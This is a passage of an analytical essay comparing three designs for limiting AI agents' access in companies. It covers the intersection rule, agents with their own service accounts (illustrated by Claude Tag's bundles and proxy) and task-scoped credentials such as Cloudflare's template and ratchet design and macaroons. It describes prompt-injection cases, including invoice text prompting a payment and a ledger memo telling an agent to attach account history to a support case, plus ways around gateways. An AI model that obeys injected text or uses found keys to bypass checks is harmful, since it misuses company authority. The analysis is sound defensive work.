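Another gap appears when one agent passes work to another. A token can list every agent in the chain, but under the standard, services should base their decisions on the subject and the current actor, and treat earlier actors as information only. Suppose Ben gives a task to an agent that can only read invoices, and it passes the task to a finance agent that can approve payments. The payment system checks Ben's permissions and the finance agent's, and both allow payments. The first agent's limit no longer applies, unless the authorisation server narrowed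 the token when the first agent passed on the task.

Permissions can also change during a task. The exchange happens once, and according to Jones and colleagues the new token does not automatically follow later changes to the old one. If the database checks only the token, an agent can keep using a permission its requester has lost until the token expires, which may be up to a minute or up to an hour later, depending on the token. WorkOS recommends checking the user's current permissions at every call. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* adds that in long chains of delegation, withdrawing a permission has to interrupt agents that are already running.

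Anthropic plans to offer the rule in Claude Tag as an additional layer, so that Claude would act only if both the channel's settings and the requester's own permissions allowed it. Anthropic had not released this layer when Borah wrote in August 2026, and its *Release notes* (2026) do not list it up to November 12, although a November 5 entry mentions "additional access controls" for large customers. Checking the requester's permissions would still not cover everyone else who reads the answer in the channel.

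### Work that nobody is asking for

The most common objection, shown in the last row of the table, is that a scheduled job has no requester, so U is empty and the agent isn't allowed to do anything. This is one of Anthropic's two reasons for not having Claude act as the user in shared channels. The other is that several people may be directing Claude at once. Agents now schedule their own tasks and respond to events long after the person who set them up has logged off.

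Microsoft accepts the objection for its own systems. Its *Understanding delegated access* calls delegated access, in which a program acts on a user's behalf, "usually a poor choice" for automation that runs with nobody signed in, and recommends giving the program its own permissions. It says delegated access may also be unsuitable for work on many people's files, such as backups. A backup program running with Ana's permissions would skip every file she cannot open.

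One reply is that the person who scheduled a job is its requester. The token exchange standard allows for this with refresh tokens, which let a program obtain new access when the user is absent. If Ana schedules a monthly report on suppliers, it runs each month with whatever permissions she has then. When she leaves the company, the report stops until somebody else takes it over. That is inconvenient, but it forces the company to find a new owner for the job.

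This reply is less convincing when an outside event starts the work. Suppose Ben sets up an agent to process invoices as they arrive by email, and one comes in overnight. The sender has no permissions at the company, and Ben has not seen the message. If the agent uses Ben's permissions, it may be following a stranger's instructions with Ben's authority, which is what prompt injection exploits.

Defenders can also have the agent find a requester when it needs one. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* recommends Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), a standard in which the agent asks for approval on the user's own device. The request can describe the proposed action, and the agent can do other work while it waits. This suits an occasional payment but would not suit a backup of thousands of files. The paper also warns that people who receive too many requests begin to approve them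 by reflex.

The remaining option is to apply the rule only to agents acting on someone's request, and to give unattended programs narrow access of their own. Microsoft's guidance amounts to this. This is sensible, but it gives up the claim that an agent must never have more access than a person.

### Requesters who may do too much themselves

An agent can stay within the requester's permissions and still do great damage. WorkOS gives the example of a senior engineer with full access to a company's live systems who asks an agent to "clean up old resources". The agent deletes a copy of the production database, something the engineer was allowed to do.

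*Why "Give the Agent the Same Access as the User" Is an Enterprise Anti-Pattern* (2026), an unsigned memo published by syzygysys, objects for this reason to giving an agent all of its user's permissions. It concedes that the objection is weaker for an agent that only reads, works on one set of documents and keeps nothing afterwards.

Attackers can exploit the same gap. *DelegateGuard* (2026) points out that an agent whose authority comes entirely from its user can still be led to use that authority for another party or purpose. If Ben asks the four-permission agent for a summary of his invoices and text in one of them prompts a payment, the intersection rule allows the payment because he and the agent may both approve payments. *DelegateGuard* treats this as a confused deputy problem. Under Siu and colleagues' definition, it would be a prompt injection instead, because Ben has the permission.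 Their definition of a confused deputy therefore covers only part of what can go wrong when an agent uses authority on somebody's behalf.

Defenders reply that A, the agent's own set of permissions, should be smaller. An assistant for routine cleanup doesn't need the power to delete production databases, whoever is using it. If the invoice agent can't approve payments, it doesn't matter that Ben can. This is a good answer for an agent with one job, but it doesn't help if Ben also uses the agent to make payments, because the agent still has that permission when he only wants a summary. The company would need separate agents for the two jobs, or some way to narrow the access for each task.

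### Knowing who Ana is in every system

Calculating A ∩ U requires U, the set of Ana's permissions, which are spread over several systems. She might have one account in Slack, another in the revenue database and a third in the supplier system. When she writes to an agent in Slack, software has to establish that all three accounts belong to her before it can check what she may do.

Inside one company, this problem is largely solved. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* finds that existing OAuth methods work well when all the systems trust the same login service and the user is present. Single sign-on gives Ana one identity across those systems, and a standard called SCIM can update her access automatically when she changes jobs or leaves. The paper identifies serious gaps when an agent works across organisations that do not share a login service.

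Part of the reason is that existing specifications have no consistent way to represent who is acting for whom across different types of token, according to *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), a draft proposed to the body that maintains internet standards. One organisation's server may issue a token naming both parties that another organisation's service cannot read.

Older systems are a problem even within one company, because many accept only a simple key. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* suggests putting a gateway in front of them that reads the token with both names, then calls the old system with the key it accepts. The gateway can apply the intersection rule, but it needs an accurate copy of Ana's permissions in the old system, because that system receives the same key whoever is asking and can't check her permissions itself. An agent that can reach the old system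 by another route, perhaps with a key it has found, can avoid the gateway's check.

Defenders can say that the rule at least fails safely. If the software finds no account for Ana, it treats U as empty and the agent does nothing. Duffy's colleagues, who had no ServiceNow accounts, would have got no answers from his agent. That is frustrating when the information is harmless, but the company can fix it by giving them access. It is more dangerous if the software confuses Ana's account with Ben's, because it will then apply the rule to the wrong person.

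### Work that properly needs more access

The most serious difficulty for the rule is that it also blocks legitimate uses of extra access, as Hardy's own example shows. The compiler used its extra access to record statistics in STAT, a file that ordinary users could not write to and that Hardy notes needed protection too. The intersection rule would have protected the billing information, but it would also have stopped the compiler from recording statistics when it ran for those users.

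The formal definitions have the same difficulty. Whenever a customer ran the compiler, the request caused it to write to STAT, which the compiler had the right to do and the customer did not. This meets all four conditions in *Proof-of-Continuity* and the definition by Siu and colleagues, although the compiler did exactly what Tymshare wanted. These definitions count every use of extra access for a requester as a failure, so they cannot be used to prove that every such use is one. Hardy's narrower complaint was that the compiler had used the authority meant for its statistics to write the user's output. His solution let it keep both authorities as long as it specified which one it was using.

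Agents have legitimate uses for extra access as well. WorkOS describes a payroll agent whose service account can read everyone's pay. It rightly tells employees their own salaries, but it will also reveal their colleagues' salaries if asked in the right way. If employees have no access to the payroll records, the intersection rule blocks both answers. Defenders of the rule have a good reply, which is to make the permissions finer. If each employee may read only their own record, the rule lets the agent read only that record for them.

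Finer permissions do not always work. If Tymshare had let every customer write to STAT, any of them could have falsified the statistics. Or suppose Ana's company wants to check, before she adds a supplier, whether the supplier's bank account belongs to an employee. Ana needs a yes or no but should not see her colleagues' bank details, so something else has to read them for her.

Defenders of this view can reply that an ordinary program with fixed steps could do that job, and Ana could be given permission to run it. The agent could then run the check for her without exceeding her permissions. Only the program would have the extra access, and an administrator could inspect its every step. This reply is strong when somebody can foresee the need and write the program. But companies use agents largely for work that nobody has planned step by step, such as finding out why revenue fell in March,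 and no one will have written a program for that.

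## The view that an agent may hold access of its own

Employees often do things for colleagues that those colleagues could not do alone. If Chloe needs a hotel bill paid, she asks Ben, who may approve payments, and nobody thinks she has bypassed a rule. People who hold the second view would treat an AI agent the same way. The company gives the agent its own identity and permissions, takes responsibility for what it does, and accepts that it will sometimes use permissions the requester lacks.

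### Whose authority it is

Ana may add suppliers because the company gave her that power, and the company can withdraw it or give it to somebody else. Because the power is the company's, the company may let an agent approve payments even though Ana can't. It may also give an agent a set of permissions that no single employee has, just as it could let its first programmer deploy code when no other employee was allowed to.

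Agency law supports this argument. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of US law that courts often cite, defines agency as a relationship in which one party acts on another's behalf and under its control. In law, the principal is the party the agent represents, a narrower meaning than in computer security. Two employees of one company are coagents. Each has a separate relationship to the company, and neither becomes the other's principal by asking for something. When Ben pays Chloe's hotel bill, he acts for the company under his own authority to pay, whether or not Chloe has any.

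The analogy with human agents is weaker once the agent has its authority. Human agents owe their principal loyalty and care, and Ben would breach those duties if he knowingly paid Chloe's rent from company funds. An AI agent owes the company neither duty, because the *Restatement* treats a computer program as a tool of the people who use it and not as a legal agent. The company therefore needs limits and supervision to provide the protection that it partly gets from Ben's duties.

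Agency law also restricts who can grant authority. An employee can appoint another agent for the company only if the company has authorised such appointments. An IT administrator who connects an AI agent to the payment system may therefore be giving it a power that only the head of finance could grant.

The argument shows that a company may give an agent more access than any employee has, but not that the agent should use that access for whoever asks.

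### Programs that exceed their users

Some programs have had more access than their users for half a century. On Unix, the family of operating systems that includes Linux, a program normally runs with the permissions of the person who starts it. Under that rule alone, people could not change their own passwords, because only the administrator's account may change the file that holds every user's password in scrambled form. Anyone who could write to that file could take over other accounts.

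Unix solves this with a marker called setuid ("set user ID"). A program with the marker runs with the permissions of its owner, whoever starts it. Ana can then change her password like this:

1. She starts the password program, which belongs to the administrator's account and has the setuid marker.
2. The operating system runs it with the administrator's permissions, but keeps a record that Ana started it.
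3. The program looks up that record and asks for Ana's current password.
4. It writes the new password to Ana's entry in the file, and stops.

The intersection rule would make this impossible, because Ana may not write to the file. In *The UNIX Time-Sharing System*, Ritchie and Thompson (1974), the creators of Unix, gave another example, of a program that keeps an accounting file nobody may read or change by other means. Tymshare gave its compiler a licence for much the same purpose. Ritchie and Thompson added that a setuid program can always identify who started it and make whatever checks on that person it needs.

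Service accounts extend the idea to programs that nobody starts by hand. A payroll system reads every employee's salary and bank details and issues the payments, and it may be that no single employee is allowed to do all of this. A deployment bot installs approved code on a company's live machines, using a key that the developers don't need to have. Because these programs hold the access, the company can give its staff less of it. Without the bot, every developer who releases software would need access to the live machines.

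The record of such programs is mixed, however. In January 2022 the security company Qualys disclosed a flaw in pkexec, a setuid program that most major Linux distributions installed by default. The program mishandled an empty list of arguments, and any user of a machine could exploit this to take full control of it. The flaw dated from 2009, so it had gone unnoticed for over twelve years in a narrow program with public code. This precedent supports giving programs extra access only when somebody is prepared to keep checking them.

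The password program also limits what people can ask of it. Ana has no permission to write to the password file, but the program lets her change her own password and no one else's. Deployment bots often depend on a similar check, because the system that stores the code records who may approve a change. A company can therefore decide separately what each person may do and what each person may ask a program to do. This is a middle option between the intersection rule and letting every user direct all of a program's access.

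### Work that belongs to a team

Claude Tag, which puts Claude into Slack channels, is a useful test of this view because Anthropic designed it for work that no single person directs. In Anthropic's *Claude Tag now reads even more of the room*, one engineer, Priya, has a theory about a problem and another, Devon, has evidence for it. Neither asks Claude for anything, but Claude connects their messages and opens a thread to investigate.

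Nobody in this example is clearly the requester. Priya's permissions might not cover the systems the investigation needs, and Devon's might not either. Claude could limit itself to the permissions they share, but its access would then shrink with almost every new person in the conversation.

Scheduled work raises a similar problem. In Claude Tag, anyone in a channel can set up a routine, a task that Claude later runs by itself. Anthropic runs routines with the channel's access instead of their creator's, so a monthly supplier report that Ana set up would continue after she left the company.

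### How Claude Tag works

Anthropic released Claude Tag in June 2026 and still labels it a public beta. *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) reports that an internal version creates 65% of the code of Anthropic's product team, so at least one company relies heavily on an agent of this kind.

Administrators set Claude's access in bundles. Anthropic defines a bundle as a named set of connections to other services, code repositories, permitted internet domains, add-ons and instructions. An administrator can apply a bundle to all of an organisation's Slack, to one workspace (a company's or division's own area of Slack), or to one channel. Anthropic says a channel gets every bundle that applies at any of these levels, so bundles set at a narrower level add to the wider ones and never replace them.

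Suppose the company applies a revenue bundle to its whole workspace and a source code bundle to the engineers' private channel. In that channel, Claude can read both, which no employee can do, and Chloe can now get revenue figures by asking Claude for them. The engineers' bundle doesn't include revenue, but the channel's settings page lists everything that applies there, including what it inherits.

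Each private channel has its own Claude identity, while all public channels in a workspace share one. Anthropic says that Claude in a legal team's channel cannot reach code unless someone has granted it access there, and that what Claude learns in a private channel never appears in the wider workspace.

Claude itself doesn't hold the passwords and keys that administrators supply. Anthropic describes how a request travels:

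1. Someone in a channel gives Claude a task, or a scheduled task begins.
2. Claude works in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment for that thread, which contains none of those credentials.
3. When Claude needs an outside system, its request goes through a program called Agent Proxy, which checks the destination against the rules for that channel.
4. If the request matches a credential's rule, the proxy takes the credential from a separate store and attaches it. If the rules allow the destination without a credential, the proxy forwards the request as it is. It blocks anything else.
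5. The outside system sees a request from Claude's service account, and Claude posts the result in the thread.

Requests to the code-hosting service GitHub go separately through a proxy that limits them to the repositories an administrator has granted, though Claude may still be able to copy public ones.

With this design, nobody can talk Claude into revealing a key from the store, because Claude never has it. Anthropic also lets administrators restrict a credential by type of request, for example to allow reading but not deleting, and by the part of a service it can call. These restrictions apply whatever Claude decides to do. The service account determines which records a request returns, so an administrator who wants Claude to see only some folders has to limit the account itself. Written instructions are no substitute, since Anthropic calls them "guidance, not an enforced guardrail".

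When Ana sends Claude a direct message from a connected account, however, Claude runs as her, with her connections and credentials. The same product therefore fits the first view in direct messages and the second in channels, and Ana can get different answers to the same question depending on where she asks it.

Anthropic acknowledges in its current documentation that if the channel's connection can open a document that the requester's own account cannot, Claude can read and summarise it for them. Anthropic made the same admission about code repositories in June.

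### Scoping a channel to its least-privileged member

Anthropic notes that administrators can avoid this by limiting Claude's access in each channel to that of the least-privileged member. If a channel contains a manager and an assistant, and the manager has all of the assistant's permissions, Claude gets the assistant's permissions. Claude then has no access that either of them lacks, so neither can use it to read a repository they aren't allowed to see.

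Many groups have no least-privileged member. Ana and Ben each have a permission that the other lacks, so the administrator would have to limit Claude to what both may do, which is to read revenue. If Chloe joined them, Claude would have no permissions left. Scoping removes the excess access, but also much of the reason for having a shared agent.

An administrator also has to redo the calculation whenever the channel's membership changes. If someone with fewer permissions joins and nobody adjusts the bundles, the agent will again have more access than someone it serves.

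Claude Tag adjusts automatically for guests, such as contractors with limited Slack accounts. By default, Anthropic disables Claude in any channel that includes a guest. An administrator can instead let Claude stay but lose all the access it inherits from the workspace while a guest is present. If a conversation was already under way, Claude restarts it with the reduced access when a workspace member next writes. Software can therefore narrow an agent's access according to who is in the channel, although this setting treats all regular members alike.

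But in the post that mentions least-privileged members, Anthropic also reports that the teams who get the most from Claude grant it generous access from the start. It reasons that each connected system makes the others more useful, because Claude can combine them in one answer. It then recommends starting with baseline access in a few channels, which administrators extend one grant at a time after reading the logs. A company could end up with very different amounts of excess access depending on which advice it follows.

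### When joining a channel gives access

If Claude offers the same access to everyone in a channel, whoever controls entry to the channel also controls who can use that access. This is the main point of *Understanding Claude Tag's access model in Slack* (2026), a review by Tenable, a security company that has a partnership with Anthropic. Tenable compares Claude Tag with Slack's own GitHub integration, which uses each person's GitHub login and so shows people only what they could already see. Everyone in a Claude Tag channel uses the same credential, which isn't tied to their own GitHub permissions.

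A person invited to a channel gains effective authority, because they can now get Claude to use its access. Tenable maintains that the invitation gives them no new permissions, which is true of recorded permissions, since the access belongs to Claude both before and after. Anthropic warns that in public channels, which most Slack users can join at will, the join policy "becomes the effective access control for whatever the bundle grants", and it tells administrators to keep powerful credentials in private channels.

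A channel can gain access without a new member or a change to any bundle. An administrator with full rights can apply a bundle to every channel whose name fits a pattern, such as all those that begin with "inc-" for incidents. Anthropic warns that anyone who can rename a channel can then make it match the pattern. If Claude is already in the channel, renaming the channel this way gives Claude the incident team's access there.

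Tenable also describes a case in which Claude did not act as itself. When a bundle included a service connected through OAuth, such as Google Drive, Claude used the login of the administrator who had connected it, much as a Copilot Studio agent can use its builder's. Anthropic now tells administrators to sign in with an account made for Claude, but they can presumably still use a personal one. That mistake could affect every channel, because the first credential an administrator adds from the main connections page works in all of them as soon as they save it.

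Tenable sent its concerns to Anthropic on June 30, 2026. Anthropic explained the access model within hours, and two days later confirmed that it had passed on Tenable's feedback about the setup process and documentation. Tenable reports no change to the access model, and its recommendations are mostly about configuration.

Defenders of the model can point out that companies have long tied access to group membership. For example, anyone who joins the group for a shared folder can open the folder. But people seldom see a channel invitation as a grant of access. Tenable recommends reviewing channel members and bundles together, and letting only named administrators add people to sensitive channels. This would make a channel more like an ordinary access group, but somewhat less useful as a place to talk.

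Customers on the Enterprise plan can also restrict Claude to people with certain roles. Anthropic says that Claude treats messages from anyone else as context and doesn't act on them. The restriction covers the whole workspace, and administrators could not set a list of permitted people for a single channel, according to Anthropic's July 2026 guide *Restrict where Claude Tag operates*. Claude Tag's rule about who may ask was much cruder than the password program's, because anyone who could make requests in a channel could request anything that the channel's access allowed.

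### Whether anything checks the person asking

Curity, which sells a competing product, agrees in *AI Agent Access Control* that Claude should have its own identity and that choosing one channel member's permissions would be arbitrary. It objects that an administrator's settings stay in force until someone changes them, that the service accounts remain valid between tasks, and that the systems Claude calls never receive the agent's and the requester's identities together. A company using Claude therefore can't have its payment system apply a rule that depends on who made the request.

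Agent Proxy checks each of Claude Tag's requests against rules about its destination and type, so Curity overstates when it writes that Claude Tag has no evaluation of individual requests. The rules don't depend on who asked, however. If Ana and Ben asked for the same payment in the same channel, the proxy would apply the same rules to both. Curity is right that the access is permanent, and it would prefer to issue credentials for each task and let them expire afterwards.

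In June, Anthropic promised two additions that would answer some of these criticisms. One was the overlay that would apply the intersection rule on top of a channel's access. The other was a one-time grant that would let a user approve a single sensitive action without permanently widening what Claude can do.

Neither the overlay nor the one-time grant seems to have arrived by early December 2026. Anthropic's release notes mention neither, but that proves little because they also omit at least one Claude Tag feature that did arrive. The current documentation is better evidence. In it, Anthropic still writes that what Claude can do with a channel's access "never changes based on who asked", which would need an exception if the overlay existed. The closest match to the one-time grant is Anthropic's remark that guests cannot approve "a tool or permission request". Members can evidently approve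 some requests, but the remark doesn't describe the grant that Anthropic promised.

The feature missing from the release notes lets people lend Claude their own access in a channel. *Claude Tag*, a page on an independent personal website, dates the feature to September 24, 2026, and retells Anthropic's example. In it, Priya asks Claude to compare a plan in her Google Drive with what her team has released. Claude reads the team's code changes through the channel's GitHub connection. It reads the plan through Priya's Drive connection, after she agrees in a prompt that only she can see. Other people's requests and scheduled tasks cannot use her connection.

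This helps only when Priya has access that the channel lacks. If A is the channel's access and U is what Priya can reach through her own connections, Claude can use anything in either set (A ∪ U) to carry out her request, whereas the overlay would limit it to what is in both (A ∩ U). The GitHub part of the task still runs with the channel's permissions, even if Priya isn't allowed to read the repository.

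The feature also weakens one of Anthropic's arguments. In June, Anthropic wrote that a shared channel could never become a way into someone's private documents, because it involved no personal credentials. That protection now depends on the owner's approval and, unless the owner chooses to review every result, on an automatic check for sensitive content. Anthropic calls the check "a screen, not a guarantee" and says the check does not test whether other people in the channel have the same access as the owner.

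### A program that does what text tells it

The comparison with setuid programs is incomplete because an agent chooses how to use its access. Programmers fixed the password program's steps in advance, so it should only change Ana's password, whatever she types. An agent connected to the revenue database can run any query its account allows, and it chooses the query after reading text, some of it from people with no authority. The flaw in pkexec was a mistake in the code, but a persuasive message can lead an agent to misuse its access even when its code has no mistakes.

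In a shared channel, many people can contribute to that text. According to Anthropic, any channel member who also belongs to the company's Claude organisation can, by default, edit the standing instructions that Claude reads there. Claude may also read web pages, comments on code and old conversations. Anthropic designs Claude to treat such material as information, not as commands, but this describes intended behaviour and doesn't enforce a limit.

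Defenders can answer that the limits are enforced outside the model. Ordinary channel members can change what Claude reads, but they cannot change its credentials. If Claude has a read-only account for three folders, no message can make that account delete a file or open a fourth folder. A company that keeps the agent's access narrow can recover some of the predictability of a fixed program without needing to know who is asking.

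This answer works better for some limits than for others. A read-only rule would stop WorkOS's payroll agent from changing salaries, but not from revealing one employee's pay to another. The password program avoids this kind of mistake by checking who started it. A company could write a similar program for Claude to call that returned only the requester's salary, but it would need reliable information about who was asking, which a channel's service account doesn't provide.

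Defenders can also reply that people act on text too. A forged invoice could fool Ben, and the company still lets him approve payments. It presumably trusts his judgement to some extent, but it also limits what he can do if deceived, for example by not letting him add suppliers. An agent might earn similar trust, but only if tests of its behaviour showed that its judgement was good enough. Until then, the case for giving an agent its own access depends mainly on whether the company could bear the loss if the agent misused all of that access.

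## The view that access should be set by the task

On the third view, an agent has too much access when it can do more than its present task requires, whether or not some person has the same access. An agent that summarises invoices should be able to read those invoices and do nothing else, and it should lose that access when it finishes. This view faults both the intersection rule and giving an agent its own access for comparing the agent with something other than the task. Under either approach, text in an invoice could still prompt a payment when Ben only wants a summary.

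This view is also sometimes more permissive. For example, an agent might need to compare two ledgers that no employee may read together. People who hold this view would not consider that access excessive if the agent could read the ledgers for only ten minutes.

### From roles to tasks

When Saltzer and Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege in 1975, they said a program should have only the permissions it needs to complete its job, regardless of what other people could do. Companies applied the principle more coarsely, giving each employee the permissions that someone in that role needs over a year, including many that the employee doesn't need on a given morning.

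In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) explains that changing a person's permissions for every task would have taken too much time and coordination. An agent's task arrives as text that software can read, so a program can choose the permissions in a fraction of a second. Noyan argues that an agent is more governable than an employee in this one respect.

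Microsoft gave companies similar advice in July 2026. It recommends designing roles around small units of work, such as creating a draft ticket, rather than around teams. The agent keeps one identity, but any extra permissions expire when the work is done. Microsoft warns that otherwise a team may give an agent a broad "Reader" role, later want it to fix the problems it finds, and grant it more access than the team intended.

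### Cloudflare's Agent Access Model

Cloudflare, which sells network and security services, published a detailed design in August 2026. Silverlock, in *The Agent Access Model*, describes the parts such a system needs and what each must guarantee, but reports no tests of the whole. The design works like this:

1. Someone writes a template for each kind of task. For example, a template might let a reconciliation task read three tables and post to one channel. The company needs one template per kind of task, however often the task runs.
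2. When a run starts, software keeps only the permissions that the template, the principal starting the task and the agent's own service all have. It then applies any limits set by the owners of the data. The result is a ceiling that nobody can raise during the run.
3. A separate program issues a credential that expires no later than the task ends. The credential works only with a key held by the harness, the software that carries out the model's tool calls. The model never receives this key, and a stolen credential is useless without it.
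4. The harness checks every action and refuses anything the ceiling doesn't include. Network controls separately block destinations the task may not reach. Nothing written in a prompt can change either set of limits.
5. When the agent reads protected data, the system removes some of its remaining permissions for the rest of the run. Silverlock calls this the Trust Ratchet.

If T is the template's permissions, U those of whoever starts the task and A the agent's own, the ceiling before the owners' limits is

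T ∩ U ∩ A.

This is the intersection rule with one more set. The table applies it to the company agent that can read revenue, add suppliers, approve payments and deploy code.

| Task | Started by | Template | Intersection rule alone | With the template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report revenue | Ben | Read revenue | Read revenue, approve payments | Read revenue |
| Pay a supplier | Ben | Approve payments | Read revenue, approve payments | Approve payments |
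| Pay a supplier | Ana | Approve payments | Read revenue, add suppliers | Nothing |

The last row shows why the task cannot be the only test. Paying a supplier needs exactly one permission, so an agent with that permission has no more access than its task requires. But Ana isn't allowed to have suppliers paid. A rule based only on the task would let her do it, because the task doesn't determine who may assign it. Cloudflare's design avoids this by keeping U in the calculation, so it adds to the comparison with people instead of replacing it. Each run must also have a single authority, fixed before it starts, so agents shared by people with different permissions remain an open problem.

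### A request refused partway through

Silverlock illustrates the design with an agent that reconciles a finance team's records every night. For ten minutes, the agent may fetch a report from a payment processor, read two ledgers, contact the processor's support desk about certain exceptions, and post a summary to the finance channel. The run then goes as follows:

1. The agent fetches the report. The company's policy classes it as protected, so the harness holds it back before the model sees it.
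2. The system withdraws access to the processor and its support desk. Every program that enforces the limits must confirm the change, and the harness keeps the report until they all have.
3. The model receives the report and reads the ledgers.
4. A memo in one ledger contains injected text telling the agent to attach the full account history to a support case.
5. The agent tries to do so, and the harness refuses. The network also refuses a direct connection to the support desk.

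The support desk was within the original ceiling, so a fixed list of permissions for the task would have allowed the request. The agent can still post its summary, but only as a status and totals in a fixed format, with no free text for account details. Silverlock acknowledges that data could still leak if an attacker controlled an approved destination, if the format allowed too much, or if the agent found a route outside the harness and the network controls.

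The refusal also has a drawback. The agent would normally discover an exception by comparing the report with the ledgers, and by then it can no longer contact the support desk. Someone would have to authorise a new task, and any protected data that task received would restrict it too, unless someone with authority lifted the restrictions. Silverlock accepts that a broad ratchet policy will block harmless work along with attacks.

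### Past access and the Chinese Wall

Financial firms had a rule of this kind long before AI agents. Brewer and Nash stated it mathematically in 1989, in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy*, for analysts who advise companies that may compete with one another. A new analyst may open any client's files. If she opens Oil Company A's, she can no longer open those of its competitor, Oil Company B, but she can still open Bank A's. Because her access depends on which files she has already opened, the computer has to record them.

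A second rule from Brewer and Nash forbids an analyst from writing to one company's files while the analyst can read another company's sensitive information. Suppose one analyst can read the files of Oil Company A and Bank A, while another can read those of Oil Company B and Bank A. If the first copied Oil Company A's plans into the bank's files, the second would have information about both competitors. Brewer and Nash make an exception for information disguised so that nobody can tell which company it concerns. The fixed-format summary in Cloudflare's example serves a similar purpose.

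Kessler (1992), in *On the Chinese Wall Model*, found the writing rule very restrictive because it let a person write to only one object, and only early on. Kessler proposed letting the set of conflicts change as people write, which gave them more freedom. Cloudflare's ratchet could become equally restrictive if many kinds of data triggered it.

Under the Chinese Wall, a restriction stays with the analyst, while under the ratchet it ends with the run. Ending it there makes sense if a new run starts without the old run's data, and Silverlock requires a check on any memory or input that carries over. But the person who ordered both runs remembers the results. Brewer and Nash warn that the rule must apply to the person, not to each program they run, or someone could read two competitors' files through separate programs. An analyst could do the same with two agent tasks unless the system also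 kept a record of what she had learned from each.

### Narrowing access as work is passed on

A task's limits are of little use if they disappear when one agent passes work to another. Attenuation prevents this by letting each agent hand over a narrower credential that the recipient cannot widen. *AIP* (2026), which proposes an identity system for agents, notes that only the server that issues an OAuth token can narrow it. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (*Macaroons*, 2014) designed a token that its holder can narrow without contacting the issuer.

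A macaroon contains a list of conditions, called caveats, and a signature. The signature comes from HMAC, a function that turns a key and a message into a short code. Anyone with the key can calculate the code, but nobody can feasibly work backwards from the code to the key. Birgisson and colleagues give the example of a service that stores data in numbered chunks and has a secret key K. With agents as the holders, the chain could run like this:

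1. The service gives an orchestrator access to every chunk. The macaroon contains a random number N and the signature s₀ = HMAC(K, N).
2. The orchestrator limits a sub-agent to chunks 100 to 500. It adds that caveat and replaces the signature with s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "chunks 100 to 500").
3. The sub-agent passes part of the work to a third agent, which only needs to read. It adds another caveat and replaces the signature with s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "read only").

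The third agent receives N, both caveats and s₂. It would need s₁ to remove the read-only caveat, and it cannot calculate s₁ from s₂. It could add a caveat allowing "chunks 1 to 1,000", but this would not widen its access, because a request has to satisfy every caveat. The service uses K to recalculate the signatures and then checks the request. If injected text causes the third agent to try to delete chunk 250, the service refuses the request.

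Surapani and colleagues note that this works only if the service can interpret the caveats. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who lets an agent send one summary to Alice. The system records this permission correctly but then issues a general credential for sending mail, so the mail service would also accept a message to Bob. Anyone who obtains a macaroon can use it unless a caveat prevents that, and only the service it is for can verify it.

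*AgentCap* (2026) proposes a stricter version for agents. Each agent signs the token it passes on, and the system checks that every token in the chain is narrower than the one before and that none has been revoked. *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that recording the chain, as token exchange can, doesn't by itself narrow anyone's permissions.

Even when each delegation narrows access perfectly, several agents can together exceed a limit they share. In another of Zhou and Zhang's examples, a user authorises an agent to buy one item, and it delegates the purchase to two others. Each buys the one item it is permitted to buy, so the user gets two. To prevent this, the agents need a common record in which the first to act reserves the purchase. Surapani and colleagues describe narrowing at every step as an intuition found in a few early proposals, not a settled consensus.

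### What the experiments found

*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) tests whether limiting an agent's permissions to those its task needs reduces the damage from an attack. The researchers worked out each task's permissions themselves and put hostile instructions into material the agent read. A small model, Llama 3.2 3B, carried out tasks from AgentDojo, a set of tests for prompt injection, with either broad or task-limited permissions. AgentDojo's checks recorded successful attacks 58.3 percentage points more often with broad permissions when each pair of runs shared the same steps until the permissions made a difference, and 33.3 points more often when the runs were independent.

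The experiment scheduled only 96 runs across all its conditions, and the researchers' ranges for the two differences were wide (25 to 92 points and 8 to 67 points). The direction of the effect is believable, but its size could differ greatly for other tasks and stronger models.

Noyan (2026), in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, tested whether software can choose the permissions, using 600 requests to agents at a fictional company with six departments and 15 permissions. A language model wrote the requests and then, in a separate step, listed the permissions each one needed. Noyan relabelled 60 of the requests by hand and, after settling the disagreements, judged the model's list exactly right for 85% of them, so some of the errors in the later test may come from the labels.

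The system grants a permission only if the department's fixed ceiling includes it, a classifier predicts from the request that the task needs it, and granting it would not complete a forbidden combination. The classifier is a small language model that Noyan trained on 500 of the requests and tested on the other 100. To measure how much access the system removed, Noyan gave high-risk permissions three times the weight of low-risk ones.

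| Permissions granted | Risk-weighted access removed | Tasks missing a permission they need |
|---|---|---|
| All fifteen | 0% | 0% |
| Department ceiling only | 27.9% | 2% |
| Classifier only | 84.2% | 21% |
| Department ceiling and classifier | 84.4% | 23% |

The 84.4% figure overstates the system's performance. The baseline is an agent that has all 15 permissions for every task, and withholding a permission the task needs counts as a reduction, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. The department ceiling is a fairer baseline, and the classifier still removes 78.3% of the risk-weighted access that the ceiling leaves. This is a large reduction, but nearly a quarter of tasks can't proceed as planned. The rules against forbidden combinations removed no further access.

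Before the experiment, Noyan decided that for real use, fewer than 10% of tasks should lack a permission they needed, and on average at least 90% of the permissions granted should be ones the task needed. No setting met both conditions. At one setting, Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger general-purpose model, left only 11% of tasks without a permission they needed, but it gave 42% of tasks at least one they didn't need. At the same setting, the trained classifier gave unneeded permissions to 23% of tasks. All the requests were legitimate, so the test didn't measure how well the system resists attacks.

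A better classifier might not help much, because it can only grant or withhold a whole permission. Permission to read databases accounted for a quarter of all unneeded grants, and it covers both harmless tables and private customer data. Noyan argues that dividing such permissions more finely would now achieve more than improving the classifier, and this seems right.

### Who writes the template

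In Cloudflare's design, people decide in advance what each task needs, which is difficult. When Noyan first derived the department ceilings from the fictional company's policy, 46 of the generated requests, all plausible, needed something the ceilings left out. For example, the finance department couldn't use the issue-tracking system. Noyan widened some ceilings, clarified the policy and generated the requests again, after which only three such cases remained.

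A real company could test its templates this way before using them, but it would still need someone to decide which access requests to allow. The legal department's agents asked for direct access to customer databases to answer data protection requests, and Noyan decided that those requests should go through the data department instead.

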